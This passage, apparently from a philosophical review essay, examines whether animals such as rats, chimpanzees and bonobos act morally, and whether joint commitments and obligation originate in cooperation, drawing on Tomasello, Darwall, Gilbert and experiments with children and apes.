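Nobuya Sato and colleagues made the trapped rat's need more obvious. They put one rat in a compartment half full of water and its cagemate of two weeks in a dry one next door, with a transparent wall and a door between them. Ninety per cent of the dry rats opened the door, and they got faster over successive sessions. When the other rat was not in water, only one rat opened it. After the pairs swapped places, rats that had been in the water were even quicker to help. Sato and colleagues think these rats drew on their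 own bad experience, though the rats had also had a chance to learn about the door from the other side. In a further test, rats that could either free the companion or get food tended to free the companion first.

A desire for company explains these results less well, since a dry companion is company too. Monsó and Andrews also cite a 2017 experiment in which Lindsay Schwartz and colleagues let rats choose between releasing a soaked rat and a dry one, and the rats consistently released the soaked one. Schwartz and colleagues attributed this to a desire for contact and an interest in the wet container. Monsó and Andrews reply that rats usually fear new things, so they should have preferred the dry companion. They add that a desire for company can coexist with a moral motive. Someone who frees a prisoner partly because she is lonely may also think that he should be free.

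The biologist Alex Kacelnik raised a more general objection. Rats in the wild live near relatives, so natural selection would favour helping whatever the helper felt. Ants also free nestmates from snares, and few people think ants are compassionate. To test whether emotion plays a part in rats, researchers have damaged the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Healthy rats prefer food for both themselves and a partner over food for themselves alone, but rats with a damaged amygdala no longer reliably do. This suggests that emotion plays a part in rats' helping, but the amygdala has other functions, and an emotion can lead an animal to help without being concern for the other.

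Hauser's lean explanation therefore fits the evidence better than the explanation that the rat wants company. A rat that finds squealing unpleasant could open the door to stop the noise. Monsó would say that distress caught from another animal is still about that animal, so this too could be a minimal moral motive. A stricter test would give the free rat an easy way to get out of sight and earshot. A rat that wanted only to end its own discomfort should leave, so if it stayed to open the door, concern for its companion's welfare would be the better explanation.

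### Patrols and peacemakers

De Waal's list also included behaviour that seems to serve a whole group. Boehm's evidence for a "collective mind" in chimpanzees includes their border patrols, in which mostly male groups move along the edge of their territory and challenge or attack neighbours who come too close. Boehm notes that the lead passes from one male to another, and that the chimpanzees glance sideways at one another when they find a possible intruder, as if to consult.

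Tomasello replies that research has to start with such observations, but that they allow many interpretations. For instance, a male about to risk a fight has good reason to check whether the others are still behind him. Boehm objects that Tomasello's experiments mostly tested pairs of chimpanzees, and nearly always with food at stake, which may make them less cooperative. Tomasello cites a 2012 study of larger groups, in which dominance and personal relationships were the main influences on behavior, as they had been in pairs. He concedes the point about food and says researchers should now test larger groups without it.

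Van Schaik and Burkart point to what primatologists call community concern, in which an individual steps into other animals' fight without taking sides and restores peace. Tomasello answers that the peacemakers are almost always dominant males. If two coalitions fight, the winner may then turn on the dominant male, so he benefits from stopping them. This explains why selection might favour peacemaking, but it does not show what the male wants when he intervenes. Tomasello himself separates a behaviour's evolutionary benefit from its motive when critics call human guilt disguised self-interest. It would help to know whether these males also stop fights that could not threaten them, such as quarrels between youngsters.

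Van Schaik and Burkart also suspect that apes differ from humans more in what they want than in what they understand. Tomasello partly agrees, since he thinks that a strong desire for food and a habit of settling disputes by rank may keep apes from cooperating in ways they otherwise could. If motivation accounts for most of the difference, apes might have more of the abilities that Darwall and Tomasello care about than their behaviour shows.

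### Could an animal be responsible?

Rowlands denies that any animal is to blame for what it does. In *Animal Morality*, an interview with IAI, he calls the medieval trials and executions of animals silly. Some philosophers now think he was too quick to deny that animals can be responsible for their actions. They test this on the case of Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male who tried to lead a female, Lola, away from the group. When she failed to do what he wanted, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died. On Rowlands's view, Duane's motives may have been bad, but nobody should blame him.

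The philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Nicolas Delon apply Strawson's account of resentment to animals. Duane seems to have been indifferent to Lola's welfare, and indifference does not require a concept of wrongness. People could also blame him without putting him on trial, just as they often judge that a stranger has behaved badly when they have no right to punish him. But Duane may be exempt from blame, as Strawson thinks young children partly are. Abbate (2014) holds that responsibility requires a belief about whether it is right or wrong to affect another's mind as one does, and that nobody has yet shown that even the most intelligent animals have such a belief. Duane's indifference would then make him dangerous but not blameworthy, as it would a small child strong enough to hurt someone.

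Bekoff and Pierce suggest instead that animals may be moral agents within their own communities, by those communities' standards. Other chimpanzees could then hold Duane responsible, if they are able to, but humans could not. Rowlands objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if moral standards apply only within a species, it is unclear why anyone should praise the gorilla Binti Jua or condemn people who mistreat gorillas. In 1996, Binti Jua cradled an unconscious boy who had fallen into her enclosure at an Illinois zoo and kept the other gorillas away from him.

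### Words and facts

Suppose everyone agreed that Eleanor's distress moved Grace, and that Grace never asked herself whether it should. Rowlands would say that Grace acted morally, Korsgaard that she was kind but not moral, and de Waal that she showed one component of morality. All three would expect the same behavior from her in the future, so their disagreement would mostly be about the word "moral".

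Isern-Mas and Gomila (2022) count both the motivation to help those one is close to and the motivation to follow an impartial norm as moral, whereas Darwall counts only the second. But they also require a feeling of obligation and an internalized expectation, so an ape's fondness for a friend would not qualify by itself.

Little of practical importance need depend on whether we call animals moral. Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst (2018), in *Animal Morality*, argue that if some animals are moral subjects, preventing them from exercising their moral abilities harms them, even if they do not suffer for it. But an elephant that lives alone has nobody to look after, and if that is a loss to her, it is a loss whether or not philosophers call her care moral.

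Evidence could settle other disagreements. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, a debate with the philosopher Tom Sorell, Rowlands says that both of them take moral behaviour to require acting for certain kinds of reason, but that they differ over whether any animals do so. For rats, the answer depends partly on whether a helper would stay when it could easily leave. For dominant males, it depends on whether they make peace when they have nothing to gain. Neither result would show that an animal can accept a complaint against itself as justified.

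## Whether two partners can create an obligation by themselves

Nobody can accept a complaint as justified unless something justifies it. In Tomasello's imagined antelope hunt, the spearer wanders off to look for honey, the chaser protests, and the spearer accepts that she is right. Tomasello originally thought the two hunters had created the justification for her protest themselves. They had agreed to hunt together, and the "we" they formed entitled each to object. Darwall agrees that humans hold one another to account in this way, but doubts that two people could have started the practice on their own.

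### Darwall's two objections

In a 2018 commentary on Tomasello's book, Darwall argues that the hunters' morality must have contained universal elements from the beginning. One of his arguments concerns what makes a demand moral. As Isern-Mas and Gomila reconstruct it, it runs roughly as follows:

- A moral demand is more than a "naked" demand, because whoever makes it claims that it is legitimate.
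- A demand is legitimate only if it rests on a norm about how persons in general should treat one another.
- A demand that is valid only between two partners rests on no such norm.
- So if the hunters' demands were valid only between the two of them, they were not yet moral demands.

If the spearer asks why he shouldn't have left, the chaser's dislike of it gives him no reason to think he did wrong. She has to say something like "people who agree to hunt together don't abandon each other", which applies to anyone who makes such an agreement, not only to the two of them.

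The other argument concerns how two people become a "we":

- Two people become committed partners only if both consent.
- Needing someone's consent means that she already has the authority to refuse, so it would wrong her to force her or to carry on as if she had agreed.
- The partners therefore have some authority over each other before they do anything together.
- Joint activity cannot be the source of an authority that it requires.

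Darwall describes a man who falls into step beside a woman and behaves as if they were out for a walk together. She has the right to tell him to stop, and that right can't come from a shared walk, because they are not on one.

Darwall added a further case in a commentary on Tomasello's 2020 article. Young children who work together tend to share the proceeds equally, and they are unlikely to have agreed on this beforehand. Tomasello explains this by saying that partners see each other as equal causes of the result. Darwall replies that partners often aren't equal causes, since one may do more than the other, or be able to play both roles when the other can play only one. He concludes that their equality must be moral rather than causal. This case is less convincing than the walk, because many people think that a partner who does most of the work deserves more.

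### The other people they might have hunted with

Tomasello had borrowed from Rousseau the idea that the "we" is more than two individuals bargaining, and so can put pressure on each of them. In his 2018 reply, he concedes that this is not enough to create an obligation. The partners can dissolve their "we" whenever they like, and nobody can settle a disagreement about what they agreed to, such as whether the spearer promised to wait only until noon.

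But Tomasello thinks Darwall goes too far in requiring a universal perspective at this early stage. He thinks the hunters needed only "partially universalizing tendencies", which they could get from living among other potential partners. Someone who has learned how to treat one partner will treat the next in much the same way, and so comes to think about partners in general. Both hunters also know how other potential partners would judge a quarrel between them. Tomasello expects these others to side with whoever kept the agreement, so even people who took no part in the agreement support it. He compares the result to seeds, which "are not plants", because it falls short of a universal perspective.

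The potential partners do settle disputes and give the hunters a reason not to walk away. It is less clear that they make the chaser's complaint legitimate. Tomasello has to explain why they would side with her. If they think that people ought to keep agreements, they already have the idea he is trying to explain. If they merely want to avoid unreliable hunters, the spearer has reason to worry about what "they" will think, a worry Tomasello himself associates with strategy rather than guilt.

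The philosopher Neil Roughley, who wrote a commentary on Tomasello's book, would add an actual third person. Lasting standards that people can reliably check seem to him to require more than two agents. He follows Adam Smith, who thought that we judge our own conduct by taking up the view of an impartial spectator. In the ideal case, the spearer sees the disapproval of a bystander with nothing at stake, identifies with her and looks at himself as she does. Tomasello thinks this helps explain how guilt can overcome self-interest. It also requires less imagination from the hunters than Tomasello's own proposal, since they need not think about people who are absent.

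He worries, however, that resentment between the partners themselves would get lost. The worry is reasonable, because an onlooker's disapproval can teach the spearer that he did something wrong, but the spearer owes his apology to the chaser. Darwall could also ask what gives the onlooker the authority to judge, as he did about the chaser. Tomasello suggests that the answer may combine a wider pool of partners, an onlooker and some universalising tendency.

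### Reading moral notions back into early humans

Roughley's introduction separates Tomasello's account of the psychological mechanisms behind moral behaviour from his account of the normative concepts that he thinks early humans used. Pettit finds the first persuasive but not the second. In *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality*, he divides the story of the early hunters into 32 steps, picks out the steps in which the hunters use notions such as respect, desert and commitment, and argues that the story works about as well without them.

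In the antelope hunt, for example, suppose the spearer is fond of the chaser, likes hunting with her and knows she will find another partner if he lets her down. He stays at his post and they both eat, though neither has ever thought that anyone owes or deserves anything. Pettit suspects that Tomasello credits the hunters with moral thoughts because modern people would have them in the same situation.

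In 2020 Pettit restated the problem as a choice between Bratman's account of acting together and Gilbert's. It is unclear how partners in Bratman's account would acquire the idea of obligation, while partners in Gilbert's must already have it, because understanding a joint commitment requires some idea of holding people responsible. Bratman added that even if a joint commitment produces a sense of obligation, that sense seems to come from the assurances the partners give each other. People can give assurances, including insincere ones, without doing anything together.

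Tomasello supports his answer, that commitments come in degrees, with an experiment that he and colleagues modelled on the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the other to catch a stag. While children were collecting small rewards, a large one that took two people to get appeared some way off. In one condition, an adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the large reward, but did not propose working together. The children went for it anyway, and if the adult then slacked, they quite often scolded her. Tomasello infers that partners can become committed just by both knowing that they need each other. In a later experiment, he and a colleague found that such unspoken commitments produced a weaker sense of obligation than spoken ones.

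This is a fair reply to Bratman, unless the adult's look counts as a silent assurance. It is a weaker reply to Pettit, because the children had grown up among people who hold one another responsible. Degrees of commitment also show how an obligation could become stronger, but not how the first one arose, since even the party guest has a slight obligation.

Tomasello also points out that early humans may have had moral notions even if the story can be told without them. But if the hunts would have gone just as well without those notions, the hunts don't explain why humans acquired them. His best attempt to explain this is what he calls cooperative rationality. When people depend on one another completely, it makes sense for them to help potential partners, share fairly and keep commitments, even if doing so would be foolish in a free-for-all. Pettit could accept that this explains why the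 hunters behaved well, and still ask why they would have thought they owed it to each other.

Pettit suggests a different origin. Older people had to teach the young how to behave, and may have presented their instructions as what one "ought" to do to give them more weight. Tomasello replies, following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, that adults' authority over children is a matter of power. A child who obeys is only conforming, and she could understand an instruction as an impersonal rule only if she already understood such rules. Instructions also cover particular acts, whereas a partner has to do whatever respect for the other turns out to require. Piaget thought that children learn this from peers, because peers can't force each other.

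So Tomasello makes the same kind of objection to Pettit that Darwall makes to Tomasello, that the proposed source presupposes what it should produce. This objection also has some force against Tomasello's own account, because two equally strong hunters can still threaten each other, and a balance of power does not make either hunter's demands legitimate.

Pettit's fuller account, in *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), relies on language and describes an imaginary society called Erewhon. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is a distinctively philosophical story, whereas Tomasello tries to explain how morality actually evolved. Pettit wants to show that creatures like us could have acquired moral concepts by natural steps, but this would not show that our ancestors acquired them that way.

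### Commitments that bind without being moral

Gilbert's view has an advantage here, because she never claims that joint commitments explain morality. In her 2018 commentary, she calls it "at best not clear" that people who understand they are jointly committed thereby understand anything specifically moral. She compares a joint commitment with a personal decision. A woman who decides to go swimming and then stays on the sofa, without changing her mind, has made a mistake, but not a moral one. When two people commit themselves jointly, it is as if they had made one decision together. Since they imposed the commitment together, each has the standing to demand that the other act on it. This is why she thinks the plunderer owes it to the pillager to search harder, even though morality forbids the raid.

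If Gilbert is right, two partners can create an obligation by themselves, but it need not be a moral one. On her account, the partners do not have to claim that their demands rest on a norm for persons in general, so Darwall's argument about legitimacy does not apply to them. She also does not list a prior right to refuse among the conditions for a joint commitment, which requires only that both parties openly express their readiness for it. Darwall objects that she makes mutual obligation essential to acting together without explaining it by the demands people address to each other. He cannot see how else to explain it, and on his explanation the partners must already have the authority to bind themselves.

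Besides his point that letting a partner down does harm, Tomasello replies that Gilbert is wrong to start from commitments that people make alone. He thinks people first make commitments to others, and learn to make them to themselves by seeing themselves as others do. He also asks where moral notions came from if the earliest joint commitments did not contain them. Gilbert was not trying to answer that question, so leaving it unanswered does not count against her.

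One of Tomasello's own examples comes close to Gilbert's position. If a man makes a promise and then discovers that keeping it would blow up the world, Tomasello says, he should break it but still show respect by telling the other person. The promise apparently still has some force even when keeping it would be terribly wrong. Tomasello would call that force moral too, and part of his disagreement with Gilbert is over how widely to use the word "moral."

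### Punishment first, conscience later

Isern-Mas and Gomila accept Darwall's objections and conclude that Tomasello should not have started with pairs. In their account, people dealt repeatedly with many members of a group, occasionally with a third person nearby who had ties to both parties. They came to expect certain behaviour from one another and got angry when someone disappointed them. The third person might support the anger or question whether it made sense. Once people were ready to punish whoever fell short, these expectations became obligations, without anyone having to make an agreement or put the rule into words.

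At this stage people follow a norm only if others follow it and expect them to. Isern-Mas and Gomila think that some norms later became moral because people internalised the punishment, so that they felt guilty whether or not anyone blamed them. Natural selection could have favoured this once groups grew too large for affection to hold them together. Someone who feels bound to do what others expect avoids the long-term consequences of disappointing them and shows that he is reliable. Isern-Mas and Gomila find some support in children, who first show embarrassment in their third year, and shame and guilt after their third birthday.

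The mechanism could make people feel bound by almost any rule. Isern-Mas and Gomila treat honour codes as an early form of moral norm, and these codes may demand that people kill or die for the group's reputation. They infer that the idea of every human being deserving equal respect is fairly recent.

They claim to escape both of Darwall's objections, and they do avoid the one about consent, because their history begins with anger and punishment, which need nobody's consent. But their norms hold for everyone in a group, whereas Darwall's hold for everyone who can make and answer demands. They also have to explain why a person regards the punishment he has internalised as deserved rather than simply dreading it, like the people Pufendorf described who obey only out of fear. They say that guilt includes a person's own judgement of what he did, and that people reject complaints that do not match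 their own view. Guilt does require such a judgement, but this does not explain the ability to judge that blame is justified.

### Obligations to people who are not partners

Several commentators on Tomasello's 2020 article doubted that obligation originates in cooperation. The psychologist Julia Marshall gives the example of a parent who has to look after a child so severely brain-damaged that it can never be a partner in anything. Marshall and colleagues told children aged five to ten in the United States, India, Germany, Japan and Uganda about a child who was hungry or had been hurt in a park, and asked whether the child's parent had to help. Children of every age and country said that the parent did, although nobody in the stories had agreed to do anything together.

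The psychologists Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis argue that adults treat infants as persons from the start, and that affection gradually develops into respect and obligation. They also ask why seeing a partner as an equal should make anyone feel obliged to her. Margaret Clark, Brian Earp and Molly Crockett add that what people owe depends on their relationship. For example, a man who gets a ride to the airport and leaves without paying has probably wronged the driver if she is a taxi driver, but not if she is his sister.

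Tomasello agrees that relationships differ in this way, but denies that obligation comes from caregiving, since other mammals also care for their young. He thinks infants and toddlers understand their parents through affection and reciprocity, and that obligation is "another voice", which assesses what a person is already inclined to do. The youngest children in Marshall's study were five, old enough to have learned what their culture expects of parents. Tomasello predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not think that parents have special obligations to their children.

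Researchers could test this prediction, but it concerns when children come to understand parental duties, not why parents have them. Tomasello traces those duties to the norms of a cultural group, which appeared in the second step of his history. So on his account, early hunters felt they owed each other a share of the meat long before anyone felt that she owed her baby care. That sounds odd but is not absurd, because a mother who loves her baby will usually look after it without feeling obliged.

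People also feel obliged to strangers. David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and Thomas Schlösser gave participants five dollars, which they could keep or hand to someone they would never meet. If they handed it over, it grew to twenty dollars, and the stranger could keep everything or send ten back. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 40 to 50 per cent, yet a clear majority handed over the five dollars, and they described this more as something they should do than as something they wanted to do. About 80 per cent of the strangers sent money back. Tomasello counts this as trust among members of a culture, which fits the second step of his history. The participants had all grown up in large societies, so the experiment cannot show whether such an obligation is older than culture.

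### Can a presupposition refute a history?

Darwall's objections concern what people must take for granted when they make demands, while Tomasello's claims concern what happened hundreds of thousands of years ago. A comparison with trade shows how one could bear on the other. Nobody can buy an axe from a man unless it is his to sell, so buying presupposes ownership and cannot be what first produced it. Ownership need not have come long before buying, though, since the two practices could have developed together out of simpler habits, such as leaving a tool alone while someone else was using it.

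Similarly, Darwall's argument about consent rules out a history in which full joint commitments came first and produced the partners' authority, but not one in which commitment and authority developed together from a simpler kind of collaboration. Darwall seems to accept this. He says only that universal elements were present in the hunters' morality "at least philosophically", and Isern-Mas and Gomila quote him as granting that natural selection could have favoured second-personal competence among people who had to forage together. Tomasello could therefore stop calling the "we" the source of authority and say instead that dependence on one another favoured people who treated a partner's refusal as something to respect. That claim needs evidence rather than conceptual analysis.

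Darwall and Tomasello still disagree about what obligation is. Darwall compares the sense of obligation to mathematical intuition, which is psychological even though numbers are not. He argues that no actual group can create an obligation just by demanding something, because the demand must also be justified. Tomasello does not see what the sense of obligation could be about except the partners' shared understanding of how to treat each other. Yet he also says that no explanation of obligation can tell us what we ought to do, which concedes much of Darwall's point.

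Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, disagree with Darwall that there is an impersonal point of view from which to justify a demand. They trace the legitimacy of norms to the demands that people actually make and recognise. This makes it hard to explain how a whole group could be wrong. Carpendale and Lewis mention Greta Thunberg, who challenged her society's ways while still very young. Tomasello replies that individuals have to judge for themselves when norms conflict, and that "we" means everyone who would be one of us, not just the group's present members. A "we" that a reformer can invoke against her own society is close to Darwall's ideal moral community, though it may leave out strangers, whom Darwall's includes.

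## Whether apes form joint commitments

Tomasello's history depends on apes having no joint commitments, the agreements that entitle each partner to object if the other drops out. If chimpanzees and bonobos make them too, early humans probably inherited the ability and did not need to hunt antelope together to acquire it. Researchers can't ask an ape whether it feels bound to a partner, so they observe what it does when a partner stops, for no apparent reason, partway through an activity that needs them both. An ape that sees the partner only as a means to an end should look for another means or give up, while one that sees the activity as something they are doing together should try to get the partner to carry on.

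### When the partner stops

In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken, Chen and Tomasello tested 32 children, half aged 18 months and half 24 months, and three young chimpanzees raised by humans. Some tasks had a prize, such as a toy that two people could get out of a long tube only by pulling both ends at once. Others were games with no prize, such as bouncing a wooden block on a trampoline that collapsed unless someone held each side. Once the child had joined in, the adult stopped and looked at the child for 15 seconds without responding.

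All 32 children tried at least once to get him to carry on by pointing at the apparatus, pushing the free handle towards him or saying things like "Lift it". On average, they communicated with him in this way in about 60% of the interruptions. Thirty also tried at least once to put a toy back after getting it out, apparently to do the task again.

The chimpanzees worked for food with a caretaker they knew well. She interrupted them 22 times, and none of them gestured to her or touched her to get her to resume. They mostly tried to manage alone in 11 of the interruptions, left or just played with the apparatus in eight, and waited in three. Warneken and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees, unlike the children, had never formed a joint goal with their partner.

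The difference between the children and the chimpanzees is smaller than it sounds. The 18-month-olds also spent most of the 15 seconds giving up or carrying on alone in about half of the interruptions, and the 24-month-olds did so in about 40%. The study tested only three chimpanzees, and they had so little interest in the trampoline that the researchers left it out of the analysis. Their glances at the caretaker were too brief to count reliably. But these chimpanzees did know how to ask for help, since in other studies they handed people containers that they couldn't open. It is fair to say that these three did not try to bring the caretaker back, but risky to say the same of chimpanzees in general.

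The children's behaviour may also have a leaner explanation, that a child points at the tube because she wants her tool to start working again. Warneken and colleagues admit they cannot fully rule this out. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) mentions a later experiment in which children tried to re-engage a partner even when they could have played the game much the same way alone. At that time, nobody had done this experiment with apes.

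### What an agreement adds

A child can want a partner to come back without thinking that the partner owes it to her. To tell the difference, researchers compare children who have agreed to play together with children who have not. In Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009), an adult either proposed a game and the child said "Okay", or the adult just joined the child's game. When the adult then stopped playing, three-year-olds tried to bring her back more often if they had agreed to play, but two-year-olds did not treat the two situations differently. So the toddlers in the 2006 experiment probably wanted to go on playing but did not yet think that the adult had broken an agreement.

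In a second experiment, the researchers lured children away from the agreed game with a more exciting one. Tomasello reports that most three-year-olds acknowledged that they were leaving. Some asked permission, some said something like "Sorry, but I'm going over there now", and some only hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. Children who had not agreed to play tended to just leave. He adds that two-year-olds do not take leave like this, but the two-year-olds in this research took part in the first experiment, which did not measure leave-taking.

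Leave-taking is useful evidence because a child who leaves a game has found something she likes better, so a wish to keep playing does not explain why she apologises.

In *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) had the child's partner, rather than the child, break off a joint activity. They had 144 children agree to play a game with a puppet, which then stopped playing. If the puppet had asked permission or said that it was leaving, the children let it go without protest and waited longer for it to come back than if it had just left. On Gilbert's view, neither partner can cancel a joint commitment alone, so merely saying that you are leaving should not be enough, but the children accepted it.

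An agreement also affects how children behave during the activity. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had three-year-olds either agree to do a puzzle with a puppet or do their own puzzle while the puppet did another. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its part when necessary.

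Keeping an agreement is stronger evidence of commitment when there is a reason to break it. Kachel and Tomasello had an adult propose a joint task to pairs of three-year-olds, who agreed to it, and then offered one child in each pair a better reward, for herself alone, if she left. According to Tomasello, the children quite often resisted, and they did so more often than children who were merely playing side by side. The agreement evidently mattered, but the children may have felt bound to the adult who proposed the task rather than to each other. Playing side by side may also be less fun than playing together, and so easier to give up.

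In a study by Hamann and colleagues, two children worked together for a reward each, and one got hers early, apparently by accident. Three-year-olds kept working until their partner had a reward too, and did so much more often than they helped a child who lacked a reward but had not been working with them. Two-year-olds, as Kachel and colleagues note, did not help a partner more than they helped other children.

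Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, made the same comparison with chimpanzees. Tomasello wrote in 2022 that the lucky chimpanzee took its food and left in almost every case, but he and his co-authors had written in the 2010 paper that chimpanzees often helped another get food even when it had not asked for help. The comparison matters more than the overall rate, and by Tomasello's account the chimpanzees helped equally often whether or not the two had started the job together.

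As Tomasello concedes, greater sympathy for a partner could also explain the children's result. If so, chimpanzees seem to lack even that.

### Bonobos that go back to their partners

Most of the evidence that apes do make joint commitments comes from grooming and play, which they do without human encouragement. Genty and colleagues described seven instances in which bonobos coordinated such activities or resumed them after an interruption. In one, two captive bonobos, Lisa and Vic, were grooming when they heard a noise, and both went to see what it was. Then they looked at each other, gestured, and went back to grooming the same parts of each other's bodies as before. Genty and colleagues suggested that each might be committed to grooming until both were ready to stop.

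The psychologist Raphaela Heesen and colleagues then staged such interruptions in an experiment published in 2020. While a bonobo was grooming with a partner, grooming itself or playing alone, they called its name or made noises that suggested food was coming. Afterwards, bonobos were more likely to go back to a partner than to a solitary activity. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2021) reports that some bonobos also signalled to the partner before breaking off. They did this more with higher-ranking partners and with partners they were not close to. Heesen and colleagues compare this to politeness, since people also tend to take more care with superiors and strangers.

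For their 2021 study, Heesen and colleagues observed 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in four zoos for about 1,300 hours and recorded what happened when a noise, another ape or a passing keeper interrupted a pair that was grooming or playing. There were 1,052 interruptions, none caused by the researchers, and on average the pairs resumed after 71% of them. When they did, they usually took up the same kind of play or groomed the same part of the body.

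Many of these interruptions were slight. Heesen and colleagues counted any break of more than three seconds in which at least one of the apes turned its attention elsewhere. Half of all the breaks that ended in resumption, including those the apes initiated themselves, lasted between 6 and 28 seconds, and the partners had mostly stayed where they were. Resuming after such a slight break is weak evidence of commitment. In the 114 cases where the apes had left the spot, they resumed in the same place about 64% of the time, which is stronger evidence.

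Heesen and colleagues expected the apes to resume most reliably with partners of very different rank and partners they were not close to, as politeness would require. They found no effect of rank difference or closeness. This counts against the comparison with politeness, but also against the idea that apes simply go back to the companions they like best.

Food made a much larger difference. When food appeared, pairs resumed after only 28% of 95 interruptions. This is the study's closest parallel to the children's bribe, but it is weak evidence that the apes' commitment lasts only until something better comes along. The food would normally have come for both partners, so neither let the other down by going to eat, just as people break off a conversation when dinner is ready. The researchers also normally counted only activities that began again within two minutes, so a pair that resumed after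 a long meal would not have counted.

### A tug-of-war with a garden hose

In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2006 method with a game they thought would suit apes better. A human and an ape pulled at opposite ends of a garden hose. The adult apes had to hold back, because they are much stronger than humans and could have ended the game with one tug. Then the human dropped the hose and stood still, either facing the ape or with their back turned. The study tested 13 bonobos aged six or more, five chimpanzees aged nine or more, and five orphaned infant bonobos aged between two and a half and four and a half.

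On the first trial, nine of the 13 older bonobos and three of the five chimpanzees (two-thirds of the adults) did something that the researchers counted as an attempt to re-engage the human. The count includes handing back the hose, jerking it through the mesh, touching the human with it and dropping it outside the cage. Only two of the older bonobos and one chimpanzee made a gesture, a call or a facial expression. Handing back the hose is a sensible way to ask for another round, but an ape that drops it outside the cage may just have finished with it.

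The researchers also expected the apes to try harder when the human was looking at them. The older bonobos responded in 20 of 30 trials when the human faced them and in 9 of 22 when the human's back was turned, but with so few animals the difference was not statistically significant. The chimpanzees responded about equally often in both conditions. Tomasello points out that in other experiments, when a human's back was turned, apes walked round to the front of her to gesture to her face. An ape that does much the same thing with the hose whether or not anyone can see it may not be addressing anyone.

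None of the infants tried to re-engage the human on the first trial. Four did so later, mostly by touching the human, usually the woman raising them. Heesen and colleagues suspect that they may have feared she was leaving. These results suggest that the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment may have been too young. Two were just over four and the third was not yet three, and bonobos depend on their mothers until they are about four or five. Human children, however, tried to bring the adult back at 18 months.

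The tug-of-war experiment also lacked the kind of control that made the 2009 experiment with children informative. The researchers did not test whether apes that had never played the game would also poke a hose at a motionless human. Heesen and colleagues recommend adding this control, as well as one in which the ape and the human play side by side. They call re-engagement necessary but not sufficient for joint commitment, since apes may re-engage a partner simply because they enjoy the game and know that it takes two players.

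### Preference or commitment

In 2022, Tomasello explained the earlier results in much the same way. Lisa and Vic may have gone back to grooming because they liked it, and the bonobos in the 2020 experiment may just have preferred company to being alone. He says researchers typically identify a commitment when partners sacrifice something to keep an activity going. The signs he looks for are persistence until both partners have reached the goal, protest when a partner fails, apologies, requests for permission, leave-taking and guilt. He admits that such signs will be hard to find in animals that don't communicate with language.

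Sacrifice alone does not show commitment. A child might refuse a bribe because she loves the game, and an ape might give up some fruit to go on being groomed. An agreement has made a difference only if the child or ape gives up more than it would for the same activity with the same partner and no agreement. The 2009 experiments with children varied whether there was an agreement, but none of the experiments with apes has done so.

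Tomasello's reply therefore succeeds against the results on resumed grooming. A wish to continue and a good memory for where one left off explain them well enough, however many instances there are. They also explain the tug-of-war results. But the two adult groups in the tug-of-war study weaken the broader conclusion from 2006 that apes do not try to bring a partner back. Dogs apparently try to bring a partner back too, according to a study that Heesen and colleagues cite. Adult apes may thus be roughly like 18-month-old children, who try to restart an activity although an agreement does not yet make any difference to them.

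The signals that bonobos gave before breaking off are harder to dismiss as evidence of joint commitment, because a bonobo that is about to leave its partner is not showing a preference for staying. Tomasello counts leave-taking as a sign of commitment, but his 2022 article mentions only the signals that bonobos gave when they came back. Fear could still explain the signals before leaving, since the bonobos signalled more to partners of higher rank, and a subordinate that simply walks off may risk a slap. Fear explains less well why they also signalled more to partners they were not close to, although an animal may be less sure how such a partner will react.

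Tomasello's own evidence about apes is thin as well. The 2006 experiment tested three juveniles with a human partner who often fed them. The experiment by Greenberg and colleagues is better, because it paired chimpanzees with each other and closely matched an experiment with children. It shows that a shared task gave chimpanzees no extra reason to help, but they were working for food, which tends to make apes competitive.

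It also matters whether the partner is a human. Tomasello describes an experiment by MacLean and Hare in which bonobos preferred playing with an object together with a human to playing with it alone, and tried to re-engage a human who stopped. When two bonobos had an object, each preferred to play alone, and neither tried to re-engage the other. Tomasello infers that apes need an especially competent and motivated partner. Captive apes may also have learnt to expect entertainment from people. Ten of the 13 older bonobos in the tug-of-war were orphans raised by human surrogate mothers, though they tried to re-engage the human about as often as the three raised by their own mothers.

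### An experiment that would decide

To tell commitment from preference, researchers would have to give apes an agreement and a reason to break it. Food tasks are probably the wrong place to look for an agreement. Tomasello describes a stag hunt by Duguid and colleagues in which two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared. They could get the bananas only by working together and giving up the raisins. Usually one chimpanzee set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard to see each other, they succeeded less often, but they never called or gestured over it before setting off, whereas children often did. Grooming and play are more promising. Heesen and colleagues report that chimpanzees and bonobos begin and end both with mutual gaze and signals.

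The experiment could therefore use pairs of adult apes that know each other and groom regularly. Some bouts would begin with one ape inviting the other with a gesture and the other responding. Others would begin with one ape coming over and grooming without an invitation. A few minutes into the bout, a keeper would offer the higher-ranking ape a treat that it could get only by leaving, and its partner would get nothing. Earlier tests would have to show that the ape liked the treat slightly better than grooming. The researchers would record whether it stayed, whether it signalled before going and whether it came back. If apes have only preferences, it should make no difference how the bout began. If they have commitments, they should stay more often, or signal before going more often, after an invitation. Testing the higher-ranking ape would make fear of the partner an unlikely explanation.

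One difficulty is that apes may send invitations when they are keenest to groom, so an ape might stay longer in those bouts just because it was enjoying them more. Researchers cannot control when two apes invite each other, but they could have a human partner either invite an ape to play and wait for its response or simply join in, choosing at random. Randomizing would deal with differences in keenness, and the version with two apes would show whether the result depended on having a human partner.

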